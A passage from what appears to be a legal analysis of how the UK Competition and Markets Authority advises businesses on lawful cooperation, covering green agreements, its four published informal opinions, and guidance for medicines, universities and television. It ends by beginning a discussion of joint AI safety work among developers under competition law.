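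Companies do not always have to work out such figures. If an agreement will raise prices only slightly and its benefits are obviously large, a description backed by evidence may be enough. If the balance is unclear, they have to quantify it. In the draft, the CMA suggested using established carbon prices to put a monetary value on emissions. Companies can discuss their method with the CMA under the open-door policy.

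The other three conditions still apply in full under the climate rule. The delivery companies would also have to show that the climate benefits matched or exceeded a legal requirement or an established national or international target.

The CMA's first reason for the rule was practical. A company that switches to cleaner but more expensive energy on its own may lose business to competitors that do not, so no company switches. The CMA thought that counting only the benefits to direct customers would have "perverse and harmful effects", because it could block agreements that solve this problem.

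That reason would apply equally well to other kinds of pollution, so it does not explain why the CMA limited the rule to climate change. The CMA justified the limit by the exceptional nature of the threat, citing the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, the UK's binding national and international commitments, and the immeasurable long-term effects of passing certain tipping points. In the draft, it also explained that it normally ignores benefits to outsiders because businesses could otherwise trade competition off against other public goals and leave some groups of consumers worse off.

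Many respondents to the consultation wanted the CMA to treat biodiversity loss in the same way as climate change. The CMA agreed that the two problems were similar in many respects but said that biodiversity loss had more varied causes, as Freshfields reports. It promised to keep the point under review. The Dutch competition authority had earlier gone further and counted benefits to the whole of society for all agreements to reduce environmental damage, but it dropped this for the European Commission's narrower approach.

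The rule also carries some legal risk. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held, in a case between Sainsbury's and Mastercard, that benefits to one group of consumers cannot make up for harm to a different group. The CMA argued in the draft that climate change is different because everyone benefits from limiting it, including the customers who pay more. The distinction is reasonable, but in the example above those customers are still £4 million a year worse off overall, and a court might think this matters. The CMA added that in any event it would not prioritise enforcement against climate change agreements that met its requirements. This would help the companies against the CMA but not in a private claim.

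### How the procedure differs from short-form opinions

| | Short-form opinion | Open-door policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agreements in any sector and for any purpose | Environmental agreements |
| Entry test | A novel or unresolved question, with an answer useful to a wider audience | Doubt about how the guidance applies, or an issue it does not cover |
| Stage | Before the parties enter into the agreement | Before the parties enter into the agreement |
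| Main document | A signed joint statement of facts | A request, with an optional submission guide |
| Timing | Two to three months from the formal request | No fixed period |
| Publication | The opinion and the statement of facts, without confidential details | A summary, with possible redaction, delay or non-publication for credible reasons |
| Protection | None from fines | No fines or director disqualification, on the conditions above |

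The most important change to the entry tests is that a question no longer has to be novel. The delivery companies can ask simply because they are unsure how the guidance applies to their vans. But the new procedure is much narrower, as it covers only environmental agreements. Makro and Palmer & Harvey could not have used it for their buying alliance, nor could the farmers and landowners have used it for their broadband rates.

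Short-form opinions took longer than the table suggests, because the two to three months excluded earlier discussions. Applicants under either procedure could not reliably predict how long the whole process would take. The open-door policy allows more flexibility over publication, which may help a company with an unannounced plan, although the company still has to persuade the CMA.

The open-door policy offers protection from fines, which short-form opinions did not, and partly restores what businesses lost when notification ended in 2004. Unlike notification, it protects an agreement only after the CMA has discussed it and no concerns remain.

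### Whether the guidance changes much

The CMA's final guidance on green agreements broadened the definition of a climate change agreement. The draft required such an agreement to contribute towards the UK's binding climate targets, but the final version requires only that it contribute to combating climate change. Ian Giles, a competition lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, thought this change might have little practical effect, because businesses must still show that the benefits match or exceed a legal requirement or target and that UK consumers benefit. *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* (Taylor) applied his remark, "may not make much difference", to the guidance as a whole. Giles otherwise welcomed the guidance and called the more permissive approach to climate change agreements a positive development.

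The CMA argues that the guidance gives businesses more certainty. In The Independent's *CMA offers guidance to help firms meet green goals without breaking law*, Cardell said that the guidance "goes further than before" in telling businesses when climate agreements will be exempt, and that the open-door policy allows the CMA to give them tailored advice. This does not answer Giles's objection, since advice does not reduce what a business has to prove, but it does make it less risky to find out whether the business has proved enough. Some businesses and charities have evidently found that worthwhile. The CMA has published responses to the Fairtrade Foundation and WWF-UK, whereas it issued no short-form opinions in seven years.

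Giles also warns that an agreement affecting several countries has to satisfy the authorities in all of them. This problem is harder to address than the first, because the European Commission does not share the CMA's climate rule. It counts wider benefits to society only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers who bear the cost. If the delivery companies also operated in France, the same agreement on electric vans could qualify for exemption in Britain but be illegal in France.

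## What the CMA has said in its published informal guidance

The CMA has published four pieces of informal guidance under its open-door policy. Ashurst's *Environmental Joint Purchasing* (2026), a law firm briefing, listed all four in February, and no fifth had been found by December.

| Applicant | Plan | Date of response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade Foundation | Supermarkets commit to buying more Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa | 21 November 2023 | 14 December 2023 |
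| WWF-UK | Supermarkets push their suppliers to set climate targets | 19 March 2024 | 20 March 2024 |
| Builders Merchants Federation | An industry uses one recommended platform to check its suppliers | 28 March 2025 | 28 or 31 March 2025 |
| 3Keel | Businesses jointly pay farmers for environmental work | 21 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 |

Only the date of the builders' merchants guidance is uncertain. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation in the UK construction* gives 28 March, while Ashurst's *CMA's informal opinion on ESG supply chain initiative* gives 31 March.

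In all four cases the CMA said it did not expect to take enforcement action. But the plans became harder to assess, and the CMA attached more conditions to its later answers.

### Supermarkets and their suppliers

Under the Fairtrade Foundation's plan, competing supermarkets would publicly commit to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa from a selected pool of producers for three to five years. With a guaranteed buyer, the producers could afford to invest in greener farming. The CMA (2023) considered whether rivals would learn too much about each other's future purchases from the public commitments. It also looked at the minimum volumes and contract lengths, which limit how freely each supermarket can buy.

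The CMA had little concern about either point, mainly because the scheme was small. It would cover less than 10% of UK cocoa imports, 5% of coffee imports and 15% of banana imports. Each supermarket would set its own shelf prices and would not tell the others how much more than the minimum it planned to buy. Third parties would collect and manage any data Fairtrade needed to run the scheme or measure its impact. The CMA thought the volume and length requirements were probably "ancillary" restrictions, which are lawful because a harmless agreement needs them to work and they go no further than necessary.

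The supermarkets would also all pay at least Fairtrade's minimum price. The CMA assessed only what the new scheme added, which excluded the minimum price because it was already part of the Fairtrade system, even though a common minimum among competing buyers might seem the most sensitive part of the plan.

The CMA warned that its assurance would lapse if the scheme grew to cover a material part of the market. Fairtrade might expand the scheme if it worked, and could then lose the assurance.

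WWF-UK, a conservation charity, had a much larger plan, involving supermarkets that together sell about 60% of the UK's groceries. Five supermarkets had agreed in November 2022 to require net-zero targets from the suppliers responsible for at least half of the emissions from their purchases. WWF-UK wanted to raise this share to 80%. The supermarkets would also reward suppliers that met the deadlines, for example with better payment terms, and penalise those that missed them, possibly by dropping their products.

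The CMA (2024) saw little danger to competition between the supermarkets, which would still decide their own prices and ranges. It was more concerned about competition between suppliers. Setting a target costs little, but the CMA assumed that most suppliers would try to meet it, which could be expensive. Suppose only three companies make a certain kind of cheese, and one cannot afford to replace its equipment. If it leaves the market, the other two have less reason to keep their prices down.

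Several features of the plan reduced this risk. Each supermarket would decide alone which suppliers to include and how to reward or penalise them. Suppliers responsible for up to 20% of a supermarket's emissions could stay outside the scheme, which allowed for those that were not ready. The supermarkets also had their own reasons to keep a choice of suppliers. The CMA consulted the Groceries Code Adjudicator, who oversees how large supermarkets treat their suppliers. The adjudicator would take a supplier's investment in the targets into account when judging whether a supermarket had given reasonable notice before dropping the supplier.

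The CMA still could not rule out harm in some product markets, so it considered whether the plan might qualify for the section 9 exemption. WWF-UK estimated that moving from 50% to 80% would cut emissions by an extra 12 million tonnes or so a year by 2030 if every grocer took part. The CMA reduced this to about 7 million tonnes because the supermarkets had only 60% of the market. At the Treasury's central value of £294 a tonne, the benefit was just over £2 billion in 2030.

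The CMA cautioned that the true figure was probably lower, since some suppliers would miss their targets and others would have cut their emissions anyway. It had no matching figure for the costs. It therefore said only that the plan "could be capable of satisfying" the conditions for exemption.

The CMA had not asked suppliers for their views, and it told WWF-UK and the supermarkets to take account of those views when carrying out the plan. It said the supermarkets should consider leaving a product out if the targets looked likely to drive out its suppliers.

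### One platform for builders' merchants

The Builders Merchants Federation (BMF) is a trade association whose 1,020 member companies have combined sales of more than £50 billion. Merchants are under growing pressure to check their suppliers' environmental and ethical records, but only about 20 of BMF's 521 merchant members were doing so. BMF wanted to recommend that the whole industry use a single online platform. Suppliers would answer one standard questionnaire, and every merchant on the platform could see their ratings. The first operator would be Verisio, which already did this work for Travis Perkins, the UK's largest distributor of building materials.

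The CMA (2025) was mainly concerned about the effect on Verisio's competitors. Merchants would remain free to use another provider, but the CMA could not rule out that they would treat the recommendation as an instruction in practice. Merchants want to be on the platform with the most suppliers, and suppliers want to be on the one with the most merchants, so an early lead can be hard to overturn. If its rivals gave up, Verisio could raise its prices or offer a worse service.

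BMF changed its plan after discussing it with the CMA, and Slaughter and May thought BMF was the first applicant to submit a revised proposal. BMF committed to holding a competition for the recommendation within 24 months of the launch and repeating it at reasonable intervals. It would also make the questionnaire available to Verisio's rivals and let merchants and suppliers move their data to another provider at no extra cost.

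The CMA made its assurance depend on these changes. It also expected BMF to give non-members equal terms, monitor the operator's prices and quality, and shorten the initial 24-month period if less time would be enough.

Other safeguards dealt with sensitive information. Merchants would not share the prices they paid or the quantities they bought, and they could see the pool of suppliers but not which competitors bought from them. The CMA wanted this limit to apply to the plan's founding members too, including Travis Perkins. BMF staff would not have access to individual merchants' data.

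BMF also submitted an assessment of the benefits, which the CMA tested. BMF compared one platform with eight and estimated savings of £3.3 million a year if merchants would otherwise have to register with several platforms, or £15.5 million if suppliers would. On the CMA's most cautious assumptions, the savings fell to £0.2 million and £1.7 million.

The CMA calculated that the climate benefits would be worth around £10 million in 2030 if the platform brought the industry's progress forward by one month. The CMA assumed the one-month figure rather than forecasting it, so the calculation shows only that a small effect would be enough to matter. It concluded that this plan could also be capable of meeting the conditions for exemption.

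### 3Keel's scheme for farmland

3Keel is a consultancy firm that runs Landscape Enterprise Networks (LENs), a scheme in which businesses and public bodies jointly pay farmers for environmental work. It launched the scheme in 2020, working closely with its client Nestlé. Since 2021 the pilots have brought more than £21 million to over 350 farmers. 3Keel asked the CMA about its procedures for an expanded version, LENs 2.0. A project in Leven, Scotland, for example, has funders including the drinks company Diageo, an electricity network company and Perth and Kinross Council, and its aims include reducing flood risk and improving water quality.

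The funders tell 3Keel what work they want, such as planting crops that protect the soil over winter. Farmers then offer to do it at a certain price, usually through a "supply aggregator" such as a grain merchant or a rivers trust. 3Keel scores the offers and matches them with funders. Finally, the funders, the farmer, the aggregator and 3Keel sign a contract that lists the price of each type of work, and every funder pays the same price for the same work.

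Some funders, such as two food manufacturers, may compete with each other, and so may the farmers. The scheme therefore involves competitors buying jointly and selling jointly, with a commercial intermediary suggesting prices. Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs*, a law firm commentary, described it as a chance for the CMA to deal with the kind of arrangement that tests the limits of competition law.

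3Keel argued that the scheme was low-risk because paying for better soil or cleaner water did not affect how food companies competed for customers, and because the funders were doing together what none of them could do alone. The CMA (2026) did not accept either argument for the scheme as a whole. It said that companies can compete on their environmental record, and noted that Nestlé publishes details of its sustainability work alongside a marketing sign-up form. Whether a funder could act alone depends on the funder and the project. A large food company, for example, could presumably pay for winter crops on a few farms by itself.

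The CMA assessed only the framework of the scheme 3Keel operates, which covers who can join, how 3Keel uses guide prices and how it manages its position as operator. The CMA declined to give detailed guidance on the joint buying and selling agreements because they would differ from project to project. The legality of each agreement would depend on who took part, whether the participants were competitors and what share of the market they had. The CMA left the parties to assess each agreement themselves, using its general guidance on horizontal agreements.

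The conditions for joining raised few problems. A funder must have an interest in a region the scheme covers, suitable environmental aims and enough money, and must commit for several years. 3Keel explained that bringing in a new funder cost too much to be worthwhile for a shorter period. The CMA found it plausible that these criteria were objective and necessary, and thought a wide range of businesses could meet them. It told 3Keel to review them regularly, apply them without discrimination and avoid excluding smaller businesses unreasonably. Farmers do not have to meet any criteria, but 3Keel has to promote the scheme widely so that farmers and aggregators it does not already know can benefit too.

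### Guide prices

3Keel gives farmers a guide price for some types of work. It calculates these prices from past prices in the scheme, the rates the government pays for similar work, and the cost of labour, fuel and other inputs. Farmers can charge more or less without penalty. 3Keel said the market was new and that some farmers had charged too little to be able to do the work. It also thought guide prices made farmers less likely to discuss prices with each other.

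The nearest precedent was the OFT's opinion on broadband wayleaves, in which two associations also wanted to recommend prices to farmers. The CMA cited that opinion but distinguished it because the associations' recommendation had counted as an agreement between their competing members, whereas 3Keel is not an association of farmers. The CMA had also seen no evidence that the farmers had agreed among themselves to use 3Keel's prices, which would probably have been a restriction by object.

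The CMA then looked at the separate agreements between 3Keel and each farmer. These are vertical agreements. A block exemption covers many vertical agreements, but only if neither side has more than 30% of its market. The CMA could not rule out that 3Keel had a larger share of a regional market for matching funders with farmers. It therefore had to consider whether guide prices could become a focal point, a figure that competitors settle on without discussing it.

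Suppose the guide price for winter crops is £120 a hectare, and a farmer could do the work profitably for £90. The farmer knows the neighbours have received the same guide price, expects them to ask for about £120, and asks for £118. Nobody has agreed anything, but the funders pay more than they would have if the farmers had worked out their prices independently.

The CMA thought farmers were less likely to follow the guide prices because the group of farmers can change and they make offers only once a year, so they cannot respond quickly if one farmer undercuts the others. The risk is greater if 3Keel has a strong position in the area, if the farmers have similar costs or if the participants have little experience of pricing the work. Inexperience is awkward for 3Keel because it is the main reason for having guide prices and also makes farmers more likely to follow them.

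Even if the guide prices restricted competition, they could still be lawful as ancillary restrictions or under the section 9 exemption. The CMA did not have enough information to judge whether they were ancillary, and 3Keel, unlike BMF, had not submitted an assessment under section 9. Macfarlanes advised future applicants to make both arguments even if they expect no competition problem.

The CMA told 3Keel to reconsider guide prices before each funding round and to use them only where a project could not work without them. Even then, 3Keel should consider giving a price range instead of a single figure. Farmers have to understand that they are free to ignore the guide prices. Neither 3Keel nor the aggregators should tell farmers what others intend to charge or have recently charged. This last restriction is hard to apply precisely, because 3Keel bases the guide prices partly on past prices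 in the scheme.

### 3Keel's position between competitors

3Keel has to deal fairly with all the funders, but it has closer business ties with some. Nestlé and Diageo advise on the scheme as strategic partners, and a funder may also be a client of 3Keel's consultancy business. The CMA saw no evidence of favouritism but thought 3Keel might have a motive for it. For instance, 3Keel could set low guide prices for the work an important client wanted, or give that client first choice of the farmers' offers. The CMA told 3Keel to adopt a conflicts of interest policy, including examples to help staff recognise a conflict. 3Keel also needs general rules for matching funders with farmers, and has to be ready to explain how it has applied them.

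An intermediary can also pass sensitive information between competitors who never speak to each other. This is called a "hub and spoke" arrangement, and the intermediary can be liable as well as the competitors. When funders sign a contract under the scheme, they know the total budget for the region, the price of each type of work and which other funders are paying for it, but not how much each of the others is buying. The CMA thought that competing funders might still learn too much about each other's purchases in some cases.

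The CMA suggested that funders should see everything about their own purchases, but only as much about other funders' purchases as they need to understand what they are buying. 3Keel could combine or anonymise the figures. It could also have only independent third parties handle sensitive information, or "clean teams" of employees who take no part in their company's day-to-day commercial decisions.

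The CMA said it did not expect to take enforcement action against the scheme's framework, subject to its conditions on membership, guide prices, conflicts of interest and matching. This assurance does not cover the joint buying and selling agreements or any exchange of sensitive information. The CMA also did not repeat the promise it made in the other three responses not to impose fines, although that promise remains in the Green Agreements Guidance.

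The CMA's web page *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme* presents the case as an example of the authority's support for "pro-growth collaboration". Macfarlanes considered the guidance something of a missed opportunity because it did not give businesses the deeper reassurance they needed, but accepted that the CMA would have required details of specific projects to go further. Ashurst was more positive, and pointed out that applicants can get advice even when parts of their plan are not final. Macfarlanes' criticism matters more for a food company deciding whether to buy alongside a competitor, because the company still has to make its own assessment of that agreement.

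### Safeguards that recur

Two of the four applications came from charities, one from a trade association and one from a consultancy, and none from the competitors themselves. A body that does not compete with the participants can collect information that they should not show each other, but it is not necessarily neutral. The CMA assessed BMF's own recommendation under the Chapter I prohibition, and 3Keel's ties to its clients created a separate risk.

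Participation was voluntary in each case, and participants kept control of their most important commercial decisions. Supermarkets set their own prices, merchants could choose another platform and farmers could ignore the guide prices. But the suppliers in WWF-UK's plan had less freedom than the supermarkets, since they could lose business if they refused to set a target.

The CMA also considered who could join each scheme. WWF-UK told the CMA that other retailers could join its plan later, and BMF's platform was open to non-members. In the Fairtrade case, openness mattered more for the producers, whom Fairtrade's producer network would select on objective and non-discriminatory terms. Excluding some competitors from a scheme can put them at a disadvantage. If only BMF members could use the platform, for example, a non-member merchant might lose a contract because it could not show it had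 checked its suppliers.

The CMA also addressed limits on sharing sensitive information in every case, but in varying detail. For BMF and 3Keel, it considered who would see which data. For WWF-UK, it assumed that the supermarkets would have adequate safeguards where needed.

It is hard to tell which of these features are essential, because the CMA has not published an unfavourable response for comparison. The CMA also did not test the applicants' claims in the market.

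### Waiting times and unpublished requests

WWF-UK applied on 29 March 2023, more than six months before the CMA published its final guidance on green agreements, and waited almost a year for a response. Part of the delay was due to WWF-UK, which took 11 weeks to answer one of the CMA's requests for information. BMF waited more than 13 months from its first request, or nine and a half months from the revised version. 3Keel applied before LENs 2.0 began in February 2025, so it waited at least ten months. The CMA did not give the date of Fairtrade's request. It responded less than six weeks after publishing the final guidance, but Fairtrade, like WWF-UK, may have applied before publication.

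These waits are much longer than the 34 days the OFT spent on the formal request on wayleaves. 3Keel launched its new scheme before it had an answer. The CMA still considered the request eligible because the scheme was only a plan when 3Keel applied. But the guidance took effect only from the date of issue, so 3Keel ran the scheme for most of a year without any assurance.

Preparing a request can also take a lot of work. The Fairtrade Foundation's *UK grocery retailers collaborate on sustainability in supply chains* credits the law firm Freshfields with making its submission possible.

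The CMA collects its four published responses on the web page *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives* (2026). Neither the page nor the responses give the number of requests the CMA has received, refused or answered privately. It may have answered more than four, because applicants can ask it not to publish. The published responses are a poor guide to an applicant's chances, since a business whose plan met serious objections could have dropped it without anyone outside the CMA knowing.

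## Approaching the CMA about other kinds of cooperation

Businesses have no formal procedure for getting the CMA's view on a plan to cooperate outside the environmental field. They can only email the CMA at an address it published on 15 August 2025 in *Collaborating with other businesses*, a short web page on the basic rules. The CMA says there that it cannot give legal advice, but that it "may be able to step in" if there is evidence that uncertainty about competition law is putting businesses off cooperation that could benefit consumers or the wider economy.

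### What the August 2025 invitation offers

Under the open-door policy for environmental agreements, the CMA examines a specific agreement and tells the parties whether it has concerns. The August 2025 invitation is much vaguer. The CMA asks businesses to report a problem. It may then issue guidance for a whole industry, give a narrower response or not respond at all. It sets no format for submissions and no deadline for its answer. It does not say whether it will publish what a business tells it, and it makes no promise about fines.

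Any business can write in, but the CMA particularly wants to hear from those in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy: advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. AI falls under digital and technologies, and the government's June 2025 plan for that sector lists it as one of six priority technologies.

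The CMA has since added a self-assessment step. In a January 2026 letter, Cardell wrote that businesses can get in touch once they have done their own analysis of whether their plan complies with the law, and if they think it would have a wider benefit, such as more investment or innovation. The CMA also asks officials, in its *Competition law guide for public authorities*, to pass on any concerns they hear from businesses.

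The invitation is part of a wider change in policy. In *Our Strategy 2026 to 2029*, published in November 2025, the CMA promised to "step up" its work to support legitimate cooperation that promotes growth. The government had asked it to consider the growth and competitiveness of the eight sectors. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027*, dated 23 March 2026, repeats the promise and gives priority to those sectors and to environmental agreements.

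The CMA also plans to be tough in some of the same areas. Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the CMA will target anti-competitive conduct in key growth sectors, especially where it stops start-ups from expanding. The CMA could therefore be more receptive than before to a joint project by large technology companies if it is open to smaller rivals, and less receptive if it shuts them out.

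The plan did not introduce a new procedure. The legal reforms the government was then consulting on mainly concerned mergers and market investigations, and would not give businesses a right to advice on their agreements. The CMA also did not report how many businesses had written to it since August, or what it had done for them.

### Evidence that the law is putting businesses off

In its annual plan, the CMA asks to hear from sectors with "concrete evidence" that worries about competition law are preventing beneficial cooperation. It has not defined what it will accept as evidence, but the word "concrete", which was not in the August invitation, suggests that a general complaint about legal uncertainty will not be enough.

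Suppose six manufacturers of delivery drones want to pool their records of battery fires. The records show when each battery failed and under what load, but also reveal which supplier made it and how many drones each company has in service. The manufacturers' lawyers think the exchange is probably lawful but cannot rule out an investigation, so the companies drop the idea.

The manufacturers would give the CMA stronger evidence if they identified the exact question their lawyers could not answer and showed that they abandoned the project because of it. A letter saying only that competition law is confusing would be weak evidence. They could also estimate how many fires the shared records might have prevented and ask the aviation regulator to confirm the figures.

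Even then, deterrence is hard to prove, because it concerns something that did not happen. A manufacturer might blame competition law when it really wanted to keep its records from its rivals. The CMA would have reason to seek evidence from people with no stake in the project.

### How the CMA chooses which problems to take up

The CMA judges submissions by the same principles it uses to choose most of its other work. The CMA (2023) lists five, which would apply to the drone manufacturers roughly as follows:

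- **Strategic significance.** The work should fit the CMA's own plans, and the CMA also takes account of the government's priorities. Advanced manufacturing is one of the eight sectors, so the manufacturers start well.
- **Impact.** The CMA considers how much good it could do and how soon. It counts the value of clarifying the law for others, so it would help if many other companies had the same question.
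- **Whether the CMA is best placed to act.** If the aviation regulator could simply require manufacturers to report battery fires, the CMA might leave the matter to the regulator.
- **Resources.** The CMA must have the staff, and the cost must be proportionate to the benefit.
- **Risk.** The CMA may decline if its help is unlikely to work, for instance because the manufacturers would still refuse to share their records for commercial reasons.

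Strategic significance and impact generally come first, and the CMA balances them against the other three without using a scoring system. It also compares each possible project with its other work at the time, and says that outsiders therefore cannot predict whether it will take a case. The manufacturers could make a strong submission and still be turned down because the CMA was busy.

The CMA also uses these principles to decide whether to open an investigation. It can therefore help businesses by announcing in advance, in a prioritisation statement, that it will not prioritise investigating a certain kind of conduct.

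The three best-documented cases of help outside the environmental field concern medicines, universities and television. None is known to have begun with a submission under the August 2025 invitation. The medicines statement came almost two years before the invitation, the CMA was already talking to universities by then, and the television letter was a reply to a government minister. These cases show what kinds of help the CMA gives, but not how it treats a single company that writes in.

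### Medicines that work better together

A combination therapy uses two or more medicines together, often from different companies. The NHS usually pays for one of them already, known as the backbone, and the other is an add-on. Before the NHS will routinely pay for the combination, a public body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) must find that it is good value.

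Many combinations fail this test. The backbone alone may cost almost as much as NICE will accept, and patients who live longer take it for longer. Suppose NICE would accept £40,000 per patient for a pair of medicines. The backbone costs £35,000 and the manufacturer of the add-on needs at least £9,000, so the pair costs at least £4,000 too much.

The backbone's manufacturer could solve the problem by paying the add-on's manufacturer £4,000 for each patient. The add-on's manufacturer could then charge the NHS £5,000 and still receive £9,000. The backbone's manufacturer might also gain, because it would sell more of its medicine to patients who lived longer. But the companies would have to negotiate the payment, and they may be competitors.

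The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) and several of its members told the CMA that companies were reluctant to negotiate because they feared an investigation. The ABPI estimated that half of NICE's appraisals of certain combination treatments for cancer since the start of 2017 had ended without a finding that the treatment was good value. NICE and NHS England confirmed the estimate and said they had considered other solutions but found none that would work without harming other patients.

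This evidence was strong on the size of the problem, since tens of thousands of patients had missed out on treatments. It was weaker on the cause, because the figures show only that combinations failed to win approval. The CMA had to rely mainly on the companies' word that competition law was stopping them from negotiating.

The ABPI did not stop at describing the problem. After discussions with the CMA, NICE and NHS England, it designed a procedure for the negotiations. In its *Prioritisation statement on combination therapies* (2023), published on 17 November, the CMA said it would not prioritise investigating companies that followed this procedure, as long as they met certain conditions:

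- They negotiate in good faith to make a combination available to NHS patients. They do not have to reach a deal.
- They share only the information they need, such as the expected number of patients and the payment the add-on's manufacturer requires. They must not reveal the confidential price that either charges the NHS, or let the other company work it out.
- They do not fix the price of either medicine or agree on anything beyond what the payment requires.
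- They limit who sees the information and do not use it for anything else.

The conditions also depend on how the NHS buys medicines. A company cannot normally raise a price once it has agreed it with the NHS, and doctors choose between these treatments mainly on medical grounds. A company that learned something about a rival would therefore have little opportunity to use that information to charge more. The CMA weighed this limited risk against the possible benefit to people with cancer and other serious illnesses, and it called that benefit a significant factor in its decision.

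The CMA did not say when the discussions began, so how long the ABPI waited is unclear. Ropes & Gray's *UK CMA publishes first of its kind statement on combination therapies*, a law firm briefing, attributes the statement to "longstanding work and lobbying" by the ABPI and others, and describes the circumstances the statement covers as very limited.

The statement also left open the main legal question, which is whether the negotiations break the Chapter I prohibition. The CMA said only that it did not intend to spend resources on answering it. The reassurance ends if the NHS changes how it sets prices or how doctors choose treatments, and the CMA can revisit the statement at any time. Companies that want to use a different procedure have to assess it themselves. The web page for the *Combination therapies prioritisation statement* (2023) listed no changes by February 2026.

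### Universities

Universities compete for students, so competition law applies to them even if they are charities. By 2025 many were short of money, and some hoped to save by working together. Universities UK, which represents them, was discussing this with the CMA as part of its work on making the sector more efficient. There is no published request like the ABPI's proposal, and the CMA did not say when the discussions began.

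On 30 May 2025 the CMA published a blog post, *Supporting higher education providers through beneficial collaborations*, which listed kinds of cooperation that were unlikely to cause concern. Universities could buy equipment together, share libraries or a data centre for AI research, help students move if a course closed, and discuss a possible merger.

The CMA's *Collaborating with other higher education providers* (2026), a fuller guide, followed almost eight months later, on 22 January. It repeats most of the list and adds advice on comparing costs and performance. The CMA considers such comparisons safer if the information is public, old or combined so that nobody can identify a particular university. For example, twenty universities could ask a consultant to calculate their average spending on laboratory equipment two years ago. It would be much riskier for them to tell each other what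 they planned to charge for a master's degree next year.

Joint courses remained the main uncertainty. In the blog post, the CMA called them a more complex area and said it was still finding out what universities had in mind. It thought a joint course might be acceptable if many universities across the country offered the subject and students had other good options. The January guide gives the same example and refers universities to the general guidance on horizontal agreements for other cases.

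This example does not help much with the cases that worried universities most. Times Higher Education's *Competition law exemption ‘needed to prevent courses dying out’*, published between the two documents, reported that university leaders still saw competition law as a barrier and worried about courses disappearing from some regions. If only two universities in a region teach German and neither can afford to continue alone, a joint course might save the subject. But local students would have few other options, so the CMA's example does not cover it. The universities could argue that the region would soon have no German degree without the joint course, but they would have to make that case themselves.

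Lawyers and commentators generally saw the guide as an explanation of existing law. Wonkhe, a higher education website, said in *The CMA publishes guidance on higher education collaborations* that the guide mainly brings existing guidance together and describes what is allowed "as things stand". Pinsent Masons thought it would encourage lawful cooperation by giving universities a framework for self-assessment. Osborne Clarke's *CMA sets out new guidance on collaborations between UK universities* (2026) advised universities to remain cautious about joint courses and about sharing sensitive data with rivals.

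The guide also offers less reassurance than the medicines statement. In the blog post, the CMA had mentioned its promise not to prioritise enforcement concerning cancer therapies and suggested that universities "could benefit in a similar way", but the guide contains no such promise. A university that still has doubts after assessing its own plan can write to the same email address as any other business.

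### Television

On 11 December 2025 Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, wrote to the CMA about public service media (broadcasters with public duties, such as the BBC and ITV) and the wider television industry. Cardell replied on 20 January 2026 with a ten-page letter intended to explain to the industry how the CMA treats mergers, partnerships and other forms of cooperation.

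More than half of the letter is about mergers. On cooperation short of a merger, Cardell summarises the Chapter I prohibition and the conditions for exemption. She says that whether the prohibition applies to public service broadcasters depends on the circumstances of each arrangement. Two broadcasters planning a joint streaming service could therefore use the letter to identify the relevant questions, but not to determine whether their plan was lawful.

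The broadcasters would also have to consider Ofcom, the communications regulator, which shares the CMA's power to enforce competition law in broadcasting, telecommunications and post. Cardell includes Ofcom in the CMA's offer to step in, so the broadcasters would be wise to talk to both.

The letter is also a reminder that ministers have powers the CMA lacks. The Chapter I prohibition does not apply when companies cooperate in order to comply with a legal requirement. If Parliament required broadcasters to run a shared emergency service, for instance, they would not need the CMA's reassurance about the cooperation this required. Ministers can also make a public policy exclusion order. Cardell offered to advise Murray on any policy or legislation the government was considering.

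The CMA gave television the quickest known answer of the three sectors but also the least specific, probably in large part because of the questions it was asked. The ABPI brought the CMA a detailed procedure and received conditions that companies could follow, whereas the letter to Murray gave general answers about a whole industry. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a business that wants a specific answer would be sensible to propose specific safeguards.

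Cardell's letter also mentions a fourth form of help, *Competing for Talent*, which the CMA published in September 2025. This guide explains how employers can comply with competition law when recruiting workers and setting their pay.

### Whether ordinary written opinions still exist

*Modernisation* (OFT442), a 2004 guideline, describes the OFT's ordinary written opinions, which were longer than short-form opinions and predated them. They had to meet the same tests of novelty and usefulness to a wider audience. The OFT also considered how important the product was to consumers, how widely other businesses were likely to copy the agreement, and how large the parties' investment was relative to their size.

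The OFT would not answer hypothetical questions or give an opinion that required much further investigation. Unlike a short-form opinion, an ordinary one could cover an agreement the parties had already made. Neither kind bound the OFT or the courts. A company could withdraw its request for an ordinary opinion, but the OFT could keep the information the company had supplied and use it in later proceedings against the company.

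Under the guideline, a business could also take the simpler route of telephoning or emailing the OFT for confidential informal advice, which was not binding. This would suit a company with a small question or an unannounced product better than a published opinion.

The CMA took over the guideline in 2014. When it published its own rules on short-form opinions that year, it referred businesses to OFT442 for information about other opinions. Ending the short-form procedure in 2021 therefore did not by itself end ordinary opinions. In the withdrawal notice, the CMA listed "opinions" among the ways it might still give non-binding views.

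But the CMA has since withdrawn OFT442 as well. In a notice on the guideline's web page, *Competition law modernisation*, the CMA explains that the EU regulation on which the guideline was based no longer applies in the UK after Brexit. The notice does not mention opinions or informal advice, so it is unclear whether the CMA meant to end them or only to remove an outdated document that happened to describe them.

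The CMA can therefore still choose to write an opinion, but it no longer has published criteria or a published procedure for requesting one. Cardell did not mention opinions in January 2026 when she listed the ways the CMA had helped businesses to cooperate. A company with a novel question could cite the 2021 notice in an email to the CMA, but planning its project around getting a written answer would be risky.

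## Judging joint AI safety work under UK competition law

AI developers can judge most joint safety work themselves using the CMA's guidance on horizontal agreements. They rarely need the CMA's advice to share the technical details of a security flaw or to do basic research together, provided they don't discuss their commercial plans. A release threshold that binds several large developers is harder to judge. An agreement to delay new models carries the most risk, because it closely resembles the agreements to limit output that the CMA treats as harmful by nature.

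None of the guidance's worked examples concerns AI safety, so developers have to reason from its general rules and from examples about other products, such as vehicle components. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have 35%, 25%, 15% and 5% of the UK market for general-purpose AI models, and several smaller companies share the remaining 20%.

### Incidents and vulnerabilities

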